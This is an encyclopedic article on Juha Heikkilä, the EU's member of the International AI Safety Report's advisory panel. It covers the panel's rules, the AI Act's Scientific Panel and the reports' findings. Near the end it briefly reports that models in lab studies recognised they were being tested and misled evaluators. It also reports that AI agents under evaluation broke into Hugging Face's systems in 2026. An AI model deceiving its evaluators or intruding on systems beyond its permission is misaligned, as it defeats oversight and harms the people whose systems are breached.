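# Juha Heikkilä, the European Union's Member of the International AI Safety Report's Advisory Panel

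## The report, its advisory panel and the EU's nominee

Juha Heikkilä is a European Commission official who advises on artificial intelligence and works on the international side of the EU's AI strategy. He has served as the European Union's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report, a recurring synthesis of research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Governments and international organisations nominate the panel's members, who advise the report's Chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The members do not write the report, so its findings do not necessarily reflect Heikkilä's opinions.

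### How the report came about

The report began at the AI Safety Summit, hosted by the UK at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, the governments present issued the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the risks of "frontier" AI (the most advanced systems of the time). On the second, they agreed to support a report that would keep their understanding of those risks up to date. Rishi Sunak, then the UK's Prime Minister, had proposed the report the week before, modelling it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that until the summit the world "did not even have a shared understanding of the risks". He also announced that every country had committed to nominate experts, which led to the creation of the advisory panel.

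The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the statement that closed the summit, limited the report to summarising the best existing research and identifying priorities for more. The report would inform policy but not make policy recommendations. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair the work and committed to providing the staff.

The report was called "State of the Science" for its first three months. On 1 February 2024, the UK government renamed it the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety and presented a panel of 32 in *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. The interim report of May 2024 had a slightly different title, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The first full report, published in January 2025, was called the *International AI Safety Report* and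 kept the interim report's title as a subtitle. A second edition followed in February 2026.

The term "general-purpose AI" also replaced "frontier AI". Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, restricted the interim report to general-purpose AI, which he defined as "AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks", because this type had advanced particularly fast. The definition covers a model that can hold a conversation, write a computer program and summarise a document, but not a chess program.

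The EU's AI Act also has rules for general-purpose AI, but some of its terms differ in meaning from the report's. In the report, "systemic risks" are those that arise from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, while in the AI Act they are risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out this difference in the glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

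Five bodies share the work, under rules that the UK published as the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*:

- The Chair, Bengio, has the final say over the content, including the wording.
- The writing group consists of researchers whom the Chair appoints to draft the text.
- The senior advisers, also the Chair's appointees, give the writing group direction and support.
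- The panel advises the Chair on the content.
- The Secretariat, at the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) with colleagues from Bengio's institute Mila in Quebec, supports the Chair and the panel.

Panel members make up a large share of the report's contributing experts. Bengio counted 75 contributing experts for the interim report, including 32 panel members. The first full report had 96, including 33 panel members after the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gained a seat.

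### Heikkilä's career

Before working on AI policy, Heikkilä earned a doctorate in linguistics from Cambridge and did research at the University of Helsinki in computational and corpus linguistics, which uses computers and large collections of text to study how people use language. According to Knowledge4Innovation, a Brussels forum on innovation policy, he became head of the Commission's Robotics and Artificial Intelligence unit in 2014. The unit was part of the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG Connect), the Commission's digital policy department.

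Much of that job was research funding. The Commission had funded work on cognitive systems, robotics and AI since 2004, and in 2014 it set up a public-private partnership to support robotics research. The OECD's biography, *Juha Heikkilä*, puts the partnership at €700 million and includes it in a larger robotics and AI programme that he oversaw. He later helped set up a successor covering AI, data and robotics.

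The unit also made policy. The OECD biography describes it as instrumental in the AI strategy that the Commission published in 2018 and in the Coordinated Plan on AI, which the Commission drew up with the member states. The unit dealt with the High-Level Expert Group, a group of outside specialists advising the Commission on AI, and worked on the "ecosystem of excellence" in the Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020. The "excellence" half of the White Paper covered research, investment and uptake, while the "trust" half sketched the regulation that became the AI Act. The biography credits Heikkilä's unit only with the first half. It lists no post in AI safety research, so the career it describes is one in research funding and strategy, though this doesn't indicate how seriously he takes the risks.

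He then became Adviser for Artificial Intelligence, responsible for developing the international dimension of the EU's AI strategy in talks with individual countries and in multilateral bodies. A seat on an international panel fits that job well. He is also a member of the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures. The heading of the OECD page still lists him as head of the robotics unit, but the biography below it describes that post as a past one.

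### DG Connect and the European AI Office

The interim report gives Heikkilä's affiliation as "DG Connect (European Union)". Eight months later, Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, listed him under "European AI Office". His job probably did not change much. The Commission launched the AI Office in June 2024, a month after the interim report came out, according to *The European AI Office*, a page on the EU's open data portal, data.europa.eu. The Office is part of DG Connect, as the German occupational safety body KAN explains in its *European AI Office*.

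The Office has a central role in implementing the AI Act, especially its rules for general-purpose AI. The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The Office also supports AI research and encourages European companies and public services to adopt AI. Its six units cover AI safety; regulation and compliance; robotics and research excellence; AI for societal good; innovation and policy coordination; and health. In remarks summarised in the ITU's *AI Governance Day*, Heikkilä called the Office's scope much broader than that of the safety institutes some countries have set up.

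The Office's staffing supports his point. It had more than 100 people after its first year and has since grown to over 140, with more than 40 in the AI safety unit, according to figures Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen gave the European Parliament, reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. An affiliation with the AI Office therefore does not make someone a safety specialist.

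The Office's tasks also include working with similar institutions worldwide and supporting international agreements on AI, according to the Western Balkans Info Hub's *European AI Office*. Soulier Avocats' *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* adds that a Lead Scientific Adviser and an Adviser for International Affairs guide the Office. Heikkilä's duties sound like those of an Adviser for International Affairs, but the law firm names nobody in that post, and the UK government lists him as Adviser for Artificial Intelligence.

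### One seat for the Union, six for its members

The EU was one of 30 "countries" that the UK government listed as represented at Bletchley Park. According to a note under the list, the word includes international organisations acting within their legislative or executive competences. The EU was the only such organisation on the list. When the UK put the panel together, it counted the EU separately from the states. New Zealand, which was not on the November list, brought the number of states to 30, and the EU and the United Nations were also represented. The OECD joined later.

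Six EU member states also had their own nominees. The names and posts below come from the panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, as updated on 4 July 2025.

| Seat | Nominee | Post |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Juha Heikkilä | Adviser on AI at the European AI Office |
| France | Guillaume Avrin | The country's AI coordinator, at the General Directorate of Enterprises |
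| Germany | Antonio Krüger | Head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) |
| Ireland | Ciarán Seoighe | Deputy Director General, Research Ireland |
| Italy | Andrea Monti | Legal expert for the government's undersecretary for digital transformation |
| Netherlands | Haroon Sheikh | Senior Research Fellow, Scientific Council for Government Policy |
| Spain | Nuria Oliver | Director, ELLIS Alicante |

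The other 21 member states, including Poland and Sweden, had no nominee of their own. For them, the EU seat was the only one on the panel with a specifically European mandate. France or Germany could raise a point with Bengio through its own nominee, and also had the Commission's official on the panel.

Membership of the UN and the OECD creates similar overlap. Every UN member state on the panel had, in a sense, a second voice through the UN's nominee, and many of these states also belong to the OECD. Unlike these bodies, the EU makes binding law for its members, including on general-purpose AI, and its nominee worked in the office that implements this law. The EU's member states chose nominees from more mixed backgrounds. Krüger and Oliver run research institutes, while Avrin coordinates AI policy for the French government.

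### Who holds the seat now

The July 2025 list is the last to put Heikkilä's name beside the EU's seat. The second edition of the report, published seven months later, lists the countries and organisations on the panel, including the EU and the same six member states, but refers readers to a website for the names.

The edition's author list includes "Juha Heikkilä" but does not label anyone's role. Roles can still be inferred from its order. The writers and senior advisers are followed by a separate alphabetical group of 32 people, from Leandro Angelo Aguirre to Liming Zhu, which includes Heikkilä. According to the abstract, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one representative, which also makes 32. The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* identifies Zhu as Australia's representative on the panel, and DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report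 published* identifies Krüger, who is also among the 32, as a panel member. The group is therefore almost certainly the panel, and Heikkilä is almost certainly the EU's representative on it.

The 2026 list no longer includes Avrin and Seoighe, though France and Ireland kept their seats. The United States had a nominee in July 2025 but is no longer among the nominating countries. Heikkilä's staying on was not unusual, since the same 24 people are listed as panel members in the interim report, the first full report and the 2026 cycle.

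So Heikkilä held the EU's seat for all three publications, up to February 2026. No later dated list naming the EU's member has been found, so it is unclear whether he still holds the seat in December 2026.

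## What the panel's rules let a member do

As a panel member, Heikkilä was entitled to comment on drafts and to have a disagreement printed in the report, but he had no vote or veto. The rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, dated 1 February 2024. Its general principles cover every edition, but its procedures formally cover only the interim report and the first full report. The rules were due for review before any later edition, but no revised version is known. In July 2025, during work on the second edition, the UK's notice about Bengio's panel still summarised the same document, so the old procedures probably carried over, at least in outline.

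### How far an objection can go

Each government chooses its own nominee. The rules set no qualifications, so a nominee doesn't have to be a scientist or independent of the government, and nothing stops a government from telling its nominee what to argue. Membership has no fixed term but is re-evaluated after each AI Safety Summit.

An invented example illustrates the remaining steps. Suppose a draft describes watermarks (hidden signals that identify text or images as AI-generated) as too easy to remove to be of much use. One panel member thinks this is too harsh. She also wants the report to recommend that governments require watermarks.

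She can raise both points at a meeting. Under the UK government's rules, the panel should meet at least twice while a report is being prepared, with Bengio in the chair, to give feedback on draft text. The Secretariat then collates the comments and coordinates the edits. Two meetings leave little time for more than 30 people to work through a long draft, so a lot probably depends on the comments the Secretariat collects.

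Her proposed recommendation can't go into the report, because the rules bar both her and Bengio from making policy recommendations. The report can still describe how well watermarks survive editing, and a government that wants a watermarking law can cite that evidence.

The factual point is more likely to succeed. Bengio and the Secretariat have to work towards consensus among the members, so a single objection is enough to start a discussion about the wording. Reports should also acknowledge where the wider expert community disagrees, and why. If she can point to studies in which watermarks survived, the writers have a reason to present the question as disputed, even if most of the panel likes the sentence as it is. The studies must be high-quality, but they don't need to be peer-reviewed.

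If the members still can't agree, Bengio decides without a vote, and no one can appeal. He could keep the sentence even if the whole panel sided with her. He also controls the report's scope, so he could drop the subject of watermarks.

The panel then receives a near-final draft. If the sentence is still in it, the member can have her differing view noted in a footnote or an appendix. This is the one thing a member can insist on, because the rules entitle members to it and don't give Bengio a right to refuse. The rules don't specify how long the note may be or whether it must name her, and the note doesn't change the main text.

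Noting a view is also the only step that has to leave a public record of what a particular member thought. The rules don't require anyone to publish drafts, comments or minutes. The finished report doesn't show whether a member persuaded Bengio to rewrite a chapter or never spoke, so it is hard to learn anything about Heikkilä's contribution from the text.

### "Technical feedback only"

The 2026 edition describes the panel's job more narrowly. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the panel "provided technical feedback only", and neither the report nor the panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), one of the shorter updates between the two editions, had used the same wording a few months earlier, in November 2025. The panel list in the first full report has no such sentence.

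The new wording probably changed little about the work, since the 2024 rules already barred policy recommendations. It mainly protects the members. Heikkilä worked in the office that implements the AI Act, and the report discusses how companies and governments manage risks that the Act also covers. Without the new wording, a reader might take his name to mean that the Commission had approved the report's account, or that the report favoured the EU's approach to regulation.

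According to Bengio and colleagues, outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers consider all of this feedback and use it "where appropriate". At that stage, they would have weighed Heikkilä's comments alongside those of well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

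Both full editions also carry a disclaimer about opinions. In January 2025, Bengio wrote that the report "does not represent the views" of the Chair, any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or the governments that supported it. The 2026 wording is "does not necessarily represent", which is more realistic because some of these people presumably agree with much of the text. Readers can't tell from either version who agrees with what.

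### The duty to promote the report

According to the UK government's list of Bengio's panel members, they "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", a task that is not in the 2024 rules. The EU is not a country, so for Heikkilä, its nominee, the phrase presumably meant the EU institutions, and perhaps also the 21 member states without a nominee of their own.

The duty has no exception for a member who disagrees with part of the report, and no stated penalty for a member who does nothing. If Heikkilä recommended the report at a conference, he would be doing what the UK expected of everyone on the panel, so the recommendation would be weak evidence of his own opinion. A specific claim about a risk, made in his own words, would be much better evidence.

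### Did governments influence the content?

The web page for the first full report, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), claims that there was "no industry or government influence over the content."

There are obvious reasons to doubt it. Governments and international organisations picked the entire panel, and many of their nominees, including Heikkilä, were serving officials. On the July 2025 list of Bengio's panel, the nominees of Kenya, Switzerland and Türkiye also worked in government departments, and the US nominee was a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. Japan nominated an industry executive, Sony's chief technology officer, and Bengio lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that reviewed the first full report.

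The UK was more involved with the text than any other government. Its AI Safety Institute hosted the Secretariat, which handled the panel's comments and advised Bengio on choosing writers and on making the report suitable for policymakers. A Commission official on the panel had far less contact with the drafts than the Secretariat's staff did.

In the foreword to the first full report, Bengio wrote that the UK government had agreed that the scientists should have "complete independence", and that he and the writers had full discretion over the content. The 2024 rules support his main point, because a government could comment through its nominee but couldn't make Bengio accept the comment.

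Whether the UK's claim is true therefore depends on what "influence" means. The claim matches the rules if "influence" means control, but it is almost certainly false if the word covers any effect on the text, because the panel exists to give feedback and the UK government adds that the Chair and writers included feedback "where needed". "No government control" would have been more accurate. The officials' comments aren't public, so outsiders can't measure how much they changed the text.

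The meaning of "independent" has also broadened. In the first full report, Bengio used the word for the experts who wrote the text. In the 2026 executive summary, Bengio and colleagues refer to "over 100 independent experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries", a description that also covers serving officials.

In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) objected that the UK "unilaterally established the procedures" and gave the Chair full editorial control. They listed this as one way the process was "not wholly inclusive", along with the small number of countries involved, most of them rich. The paper grew out of a workshop run by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. Kwan Yee Ng, one of the co-authors, also belonged to the report's writing group.

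The UK government gives a different account, describing the rules as "agreed by the Chair and Expert Advisory Panel". Both accounts could be right. The UK published the rules and the panel's membership on the same day, so it may have drafted the rules alone and got the members' agreement as they joined.

The criticism makes more sense when the report is compared with its model, in Sunak's view, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Representatives of 195 governments approve the climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line. Pouget and colleagues point out that this gives governments a stake in the findings. But they add that a full cycle typically takes five to seven years, and that critics have accused the climate panel of softening its predictions to reach a compromise. Bengio's interim report came out about six months after Bletchley. The UN committee on the effects of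 atomic radiation is a closer match for the AI panel, because its member governments review drafts without approving them.

Pouget and colleagues didn't want governments to approve Bengio's report either. They proposed a slower UN report with governments deeply involved, and a separate annual report on advanced AI under the editorial control of independent academics. Policymakers would have a limited role in the annual report, such as endorsing the list of questions. A panel member in Heikkilä's position might then have had more say over the report's scope and less over its drafts. Pouget and colleagues also had doubts about leaving such a report with a network of national AI safety institutes, an option they rated "mixed" on independence because government-funded institutes remain subject to political influence at home.

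### The EU's own Scientific Panel

The AI Act has a separate expert body with a similar name, the Scientific Panel. On 1 June 2026, the European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to it for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The Scientific Panel advises the European AI Office and national authorities on enforcing the Act, especially its rules for general-purpose AI.

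*Article 68* of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, provides the legal basis, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. The table compares them with the UK's 2024 rules for the international panel.

| | International panel | AI Act Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Political agreement at Bletchley; rules published by the UK | EU law |
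| Selection | Each government or organisation nominates its own member | The Commission chooses from applicants |
| Instructions from others | No rule | Members serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from anyone |
| Ties to AI companies | No bar, but reports should be open about contributors' interests | No job or contract with an AI provider that could affect independence; public declaration of interests |
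| Nationality | One seat per country or organisation | At least four-fifths from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway; at most three from any of these countries |
| If members disagree | The Chair decides, and members can have their view noted | A simple majority is enough for a formal alert |

The Scientific Panel's most important power is to send the AI Office a formal alert, called a "qualified alert". Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can do this when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or when a model appears to meet the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", the category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*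 (2026) explains.

An alert needs votes from 31 of the panel's 60 members. It must set out the facts and the reasons and give a contact at the company. Under the European Commission's regulation, the AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to process it, though it can ask for more information first. The office must decide whether to close the alert or use its powers to request documents from the company, evaluate the model or ask for changes, and the experts can't determine what it decides.

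They can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a company. This takes the support of a third of the members, or 20 people, and the AI Office can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate.

The international panel has nothing comparable. Its members advise on the text of a report, and no company or government has to respond to what they write. If Heikkilä had become worried about a particular model, he could have suggested a sentence about it for the report, but any action under the AI Act would have had to come through his employer, the Commission.

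The Scientific Panel also works much closer to current events. The European Commission convened a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss self-improving AI systems and incidents in which people lost control of AI models. The panel met again on 23 November, its first meeting in person, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

Bengio is one of the 60 experts who advise the Commission under the AI Act. Heikkilä, a Commission official, is not one of them, but he advises Bengio on the international report.

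## What the 2024 and 2025 reports say and what they record of the panel

The interim report names one panel member who disagreed with it, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, and the first full report names none. Neither links Heikkilä to any finding, comment or change, but they do show the text he was advising on and roughly when the panel as a whole commented.

### The interim report

The interim report came out in May 2024, in time for the AI summit in Seoul. According to Bengio's foreword, the panel helped shape the scope at the start and later commented on the full draft. Its work on the scope may have mattered more, because the scope determined which harms the report covered. The report dealt only with general-purpose AI and didn't try to assess its benefits.

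Bengio also kept companies out of the process to avoid conflicts of interest, although one of the panel members, Hiroaki Kitano, worked for Sony.

The report sorts risks into three classes:

- **Malicious use** is harm that someone intends. For example, a fraudster uses AI to write convincing phishing emails.
- **Malfunctions** cause harm that nobody intends. For example, a system used in recruitment favours one group of applicants over another.
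- **Systemic risks** come from the wide adoption of AI. For example, many banks rely on the same few models, and a single bug disrupts all of them at once.

Of these risks, scams, fake sexual images and bias were already well documented. The 2024 report found no strong evidence that the AI of the time was more useful than the internet to someone planning a biological attack, and no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated hacking. These judgements concerned models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and some were out of date by the next edition.

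The experts disagreed most about the pace of progress. Each year, developers were using about four times more computing power and about 2.5 times more data to train the leading models. If the trend continued, some models at the end of 2026 would take 40 to 100 times more computing power to train than the largest of 2023. Some experts thought larger models and refinements of existing methods could bring rapid progress and fix problems such as factual errors. Others thought this would take new research breakthroughs, and some considered a slowdown by far the most likely outcome.

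They also disagreed about loss of control, which the interim report defines as a situation where society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even when they are clearly causing harm. They broadly agreed that the systems of 2024 weren't capable of causing this. They disagreed about how plausible it was with future systems that could plan and pursue goals on their own, when it might happen and how hard it would be to prevent.

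In his summary, Bengio attributes many of the disagreements to different expectations about what society will do to limit the risks and how well that will work. Two experts can accept the same studies and still disagree because only one of them expects companies and regulators to react in time, so more technical research wouldn't settle every disagreement.

### Seoighe's two objections

The interim report has a page near the end, headed "Differing views", where members could have a disagreement noted. It has two entries, both from Seoighe, who was then at Science Foundation Ireland.

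His first objection was that the tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the report described the future as open, but he thought the language could give the impression that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take the report less seriously.

Second, Seoighe asked that future editions assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, and include regulatory as well as technical solutions. He also wanted them to cover human-rights and fundamental-rights assessments carried out before AI systems are developed and deployed, and called the lack of this coverage a significant omission.

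The first full report partly met the objection about tone. In his new list of key findings, Bengio warns that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism", then reminds readers that people's choices will decide what happens. The introductory pages also state that AI is helpful in most applications, most of the time. Seoighe's objection may have prompted these changes, but Bengio doesn't explain them. The second request had less success. The contents page lists no chapter on education or fundamental rights, and the report still doesn't comment on which policies are appropriate.

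Heikkilä and the other 30 members were not necessarily content with the interim report. Noting a view was optional, so a member could disagree without recording it. A member whose comment had led to a change no longer had anything to object to. Some nominees were serving officials, who may have been reluctant to put a personal objection in a document that their governments were supporting. Nobody published the comments on drafts under members' names.

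The interim report gives a reason not to read silence as agreement. Its summary, written on behalf of the contributing experts, states that "we continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". A page with two entries by one person can't list all of those disagreements, though some were presumably among the writers and senior advisers.

There is no evidence whether Heikkilä sympathised with Seoighe's second point, though one might guess that he did, since EU law also deals with fundamental rights.

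The same problem affects changes between the two versions. The interim report's conclusion cites the precautionary principle, the idea that protective action shouldn't have to wait for proof of harm, and says it implies "an urgent need to broker consensus" on AI's risks. The corresponding passage in the January 2025 conclusion still refers to an urgent need, now for international agreement, but no longer mentions the principle. A panel member may have objected to it, or a writer may have thought the sentence read better without it.

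### The first full report

By January 2025, Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science and technology, had joined the panel. Bengio had also dropped the ban on input from companies. His 14 industry reviewers included China's Zhipu but not OpenAI, and he lists another 19 under civil society.

Some of the evidence had changed in eight months. On biological weapons, Bengio's report describes experiments in which an AI system sometimes produced better plans than human experts with internet access. In response, one company raised its assessment of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". Researchers had also built systems that could find and exploit some software vulnerabilities without help.

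The experts still disagreed widely about loss of control. Some considered it implausible within the next several years, others considered it likely, and a third group thought the likelihood was modest but the potential harm severe enough to deserve attention. But they broadly agreed that existing systems weren't capable of it, though the writers noted modest progress in skills it would probably require, such as evading human oversight.

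A new chapter covers open-weight models, which anyone can download once they are released. Outside researchers can study such a model and find its flaws, but the developer can't recall the copies or ensure that every copy gets a safety update. Bengio's report records a high-level consensus that the right measure is "marginal risk", or how much a release adds to existing risk. For example, releasing a model adds little risk if it gives instructions that anyone can find with a search engine.

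The report also introduces the "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless, while those that wait for proof may find it is too late. One of its examples is students' use of AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

The writers stopped work on 5 December 2024, before OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, so the report was already behind when it was published. Bengio added a note at the front saying that o3 had beaten many human experts on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning, and had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many others had until recently thought out of reach. He advised readers to keep this in mind when reading the risk assessments. The note is headed as the Chair's own, so it is even weaker evidence of what panel members thought than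 the main text.

The first full report has no "Differing views" page. The contents page doesn't list one, and only a list of acronyms, the glossary and a citation guide come between the conclusion and the references. Either no member asked to have a view noted, or any requests were settled before publication. Seoighe, the only member who had objected publicly the first time, was still on the panel but didn't do so again.

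The citation guide could mislead readers about Heikkilä's role. It lists "J. Heikkilä" among the authors, with the rest of the panel, after the writers and senior advisers, although he advised on the text and didn't write it. The disclaimer is a better guide to his role because it separates the text from its advisers' opinions.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Both versions use "systemic risks" for the third class of risks. In the January 2025 version, this class has six parts: labour markets, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright.

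The AI Act, by contrast, ties the term to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, because of either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products and services built on the models.

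The table applies both definitions to some examples. The answers in the last column are a reading of the Act's wording, not official rulings.

| Example | Class in the report | Systemic risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model helps someone make a biological weapon | Malicious use | Probably |
| A leading model escapes human control | Malfunction | Probably |
| Companies replace clerical staff with ordinary AI tools | Systemic risk | Probably not, since the tools don't need the most advanced capabilities |
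| Data centres use more water and electricity | Systemic risk | Probably not, since this comes from the amount of computing and not from what a model can do |
| A bug in one leading model disrupts many banks | Systemic risk | Possibly, because of the model's reach |

A civil servant researching "systemic risk" in the AI Act's sense would therefore find more relevant evidence in the report's chapters on biological attacks and loss of control than in those on systemic risks. The difference matters in practice because the Act attaches legal duties to the term. Bengio's glossary has included a warning about the difference since January 2025, but there is no record of who suggested it.

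The legal meaning isn't settled either. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act builds the uncertainty about these risks into the law, as a flexible category with unclear limits, rather than resolving it. Some of this flexibility is deliberate. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that the computing threshold for "systemic risk" models should change as technology improves and that the AI Office should consult scientists about it. A scientific report shared by governments could help with this if its readers translate the terms.

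### From late 2025 to the UN's report

The findings of the 2024 and January 2025 reports are now dated. By October 2025, Bengio had concluded that the field was moving too quickly for one report a year, and he began publishing shorter "Key Updates" between editions.

In the first of these, Bengio reported that many of the biggest recent gains had come from training models to reason step by step and giving them more computing power when answering, and that building larger models had mattered less than before. The best models had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Within a year, the length of software task that leading systems could complete half the time had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours of human work. In a few laboratory studies, models had also recognised that they were being tested and misled the evaluators. The second update, on safeguards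 and risk management, followed in November.

Bengio and colleagues limited the second edition, published in February 2026, to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, the environment, privacy and copyright as topics. The section on systemic risks has only two chapters, one on labour markets and a new one on human autonomy. This moved the report further from what Seoighe had asked for in 2024. Bengio and colleagues presented the narrower scope as complementing other assessments of broader concerns such as human rights, including the work of a new UN panel.

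The United States no longer had a nominee by then, although the October update had still counted 30 countries on the panel. Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the second edition.

The UN body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Its 40 members issue findings in the UN panel's name, while Heikkilä and his colleagues only advise Bengio on his findings.

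The UN panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). It covers seven areas, including education, human rights, democracy and child safety, so several subjects Seoighe had wanted now have an international assessment, though not in the report he was advising on. It also covers AI's opportunities, which Bengio's reports left out. The UN panel's central worry is that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act, which is nearly identical to the "evidence dilemma" of January 2025. Days after the release, all 193 UN member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew on the report, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

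The evidence on loss of control has changed the most. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), published by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Bengio wrote that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three had now occurred together in a real system. The panel didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it found that stopping this incident didn't guarantee that people could reliably control even today's AI agents.

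## What Heikkilä has said in public about AI risk and governance

In his recorded remarks, Heikkilä mostly explains the AI Act, which he presents as a way to get people to trust AI enough to use it. He has made no known public comment on the International AI Safety Report or its findings.

Heikkilä came closest to discussing shared scientific evidence on 26 June 2025 at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting. He called the UN's planned scientific panel on AI "quite a crucial component", according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025), a machine-generated account of the session. This suggests that he supports having an international scientific body, but the panel didn't exist until two months later, so he had no findings from it to judge.

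The Commission takes part in the international network of AI safety institutes, which would be another natural place for Heikkilä to discuss the report. However, Australia's Department of Industry names a different Commission official, Lucilla Sioli, among the representatives at the network's Vancouver meeting.

### Geneva, May 2024

Heikkilä made his fullest recorded statement at AI Governance Day, which the ITU, the UN's agency for digital technologies, held in Geneva on 29 May 2024. The interim report had come out on 17 May, according to techUK's *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report*, and the UK expected panel members to promote the findings. Heikkilä had an obvious opportunity to mention the report, but he didn't do so in his answer on the AI Act. The ITU's account of the day does mention it, but in a passage on national safety institutes.

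The moderator, Ebtesam Almazrouei, asked Heikkilä how the AI Act would work in practice and how to measure its success. A separate session covered AI safety and risk, and its speakers included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and OpenAI's Lane Dilg.

Digital Watch's *State of play of major global AI Governance processes* (2024) contains the whole answer. It is another machine-made transcript and at one point calls him "Yuhua Haikila", so its exact wording may not be reliable. The two passages that the ITU quotes closely match the transcript.

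Heikkilä began by saying that the Act differed from other countries' efforts because it was legally binding, covered AI across the whole economy and applied equally to public and private providers in all 27 member states. Alan Davidson, the American speaker on his panel, described a different approach, which had started with voluntary commitments from AI companies and continued with an executive order.

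The Act would apply in stages to give providers time to prepare. Heikkilä said its bans would apply six months after it came into force, the rules for general-purpose AI after 12 months, and those for high-risk systems after 24 or 36 months.

He then described the checks on high-risk systems, which follow the EU's existing approach to product safety. Suppose a company wants to sell software that looks for tumours in medical scans. A notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to check products, first examines whether the software meets the Act's requirements. If it does, the company can add the CE marking, the label for products that comply with EU rules, and sell the software. National market surveillance authorities watch for problems once hospitals are using it.

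This description was simplified. Under Article 43 of the Act, providers of many high-risk systems, including software that ranks job applicants, check their own compliance.

Heikkilä also told the audience that the Act regulates certain uses of AI and not the technology itself. That is a fair summary of the rules for medical or recruitment software, but it fits the rules for general-purpose AI less well, because these apply to models that people can use for almost anything.

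He came closest to discussing severe risks when he described the AI Office. He said it would have special powers over general-purpose models, including the power to evaluate them and request measures from their providers, particularly where a model carries a "systemic risk". He used the term in the Act's sense, but gave no examples and didn't say how likely or how close he thought such risks were.

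He said the Office has a wider remit than a safety institute because the Act protects health and fundamental rights as well as safety. The Office would still be the EU partner for safety institutes in other countries. This description doesn't show how important he considers safety compared with the rest of the Office's work.

### The Internet Governance Forum and São Paulo, 2025

By June 2025, Heikkilä was putting more emphasis on how little the AI Act covers. According to Digital Watch, he estimated at the Internet Governance Forum that the Act would not affect about 80% of AI systems, "maybe even 85%". It has little effect on a company with an ordinary spam filter, for example.

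The estimate is useful evidence against the view that the EU regulates all AI heavily, but it is a poor measure of how much risk the Act covers because it counts every system equally. Thousands of products can depend on one general-purpose model, and the dangers that experts disagreed about most in Bengio's reports, such as loss of control, would come from a small number of very capable models. A law could leave 85% of systems alone and still cover nearly all of the severe risk, or miss most of it.

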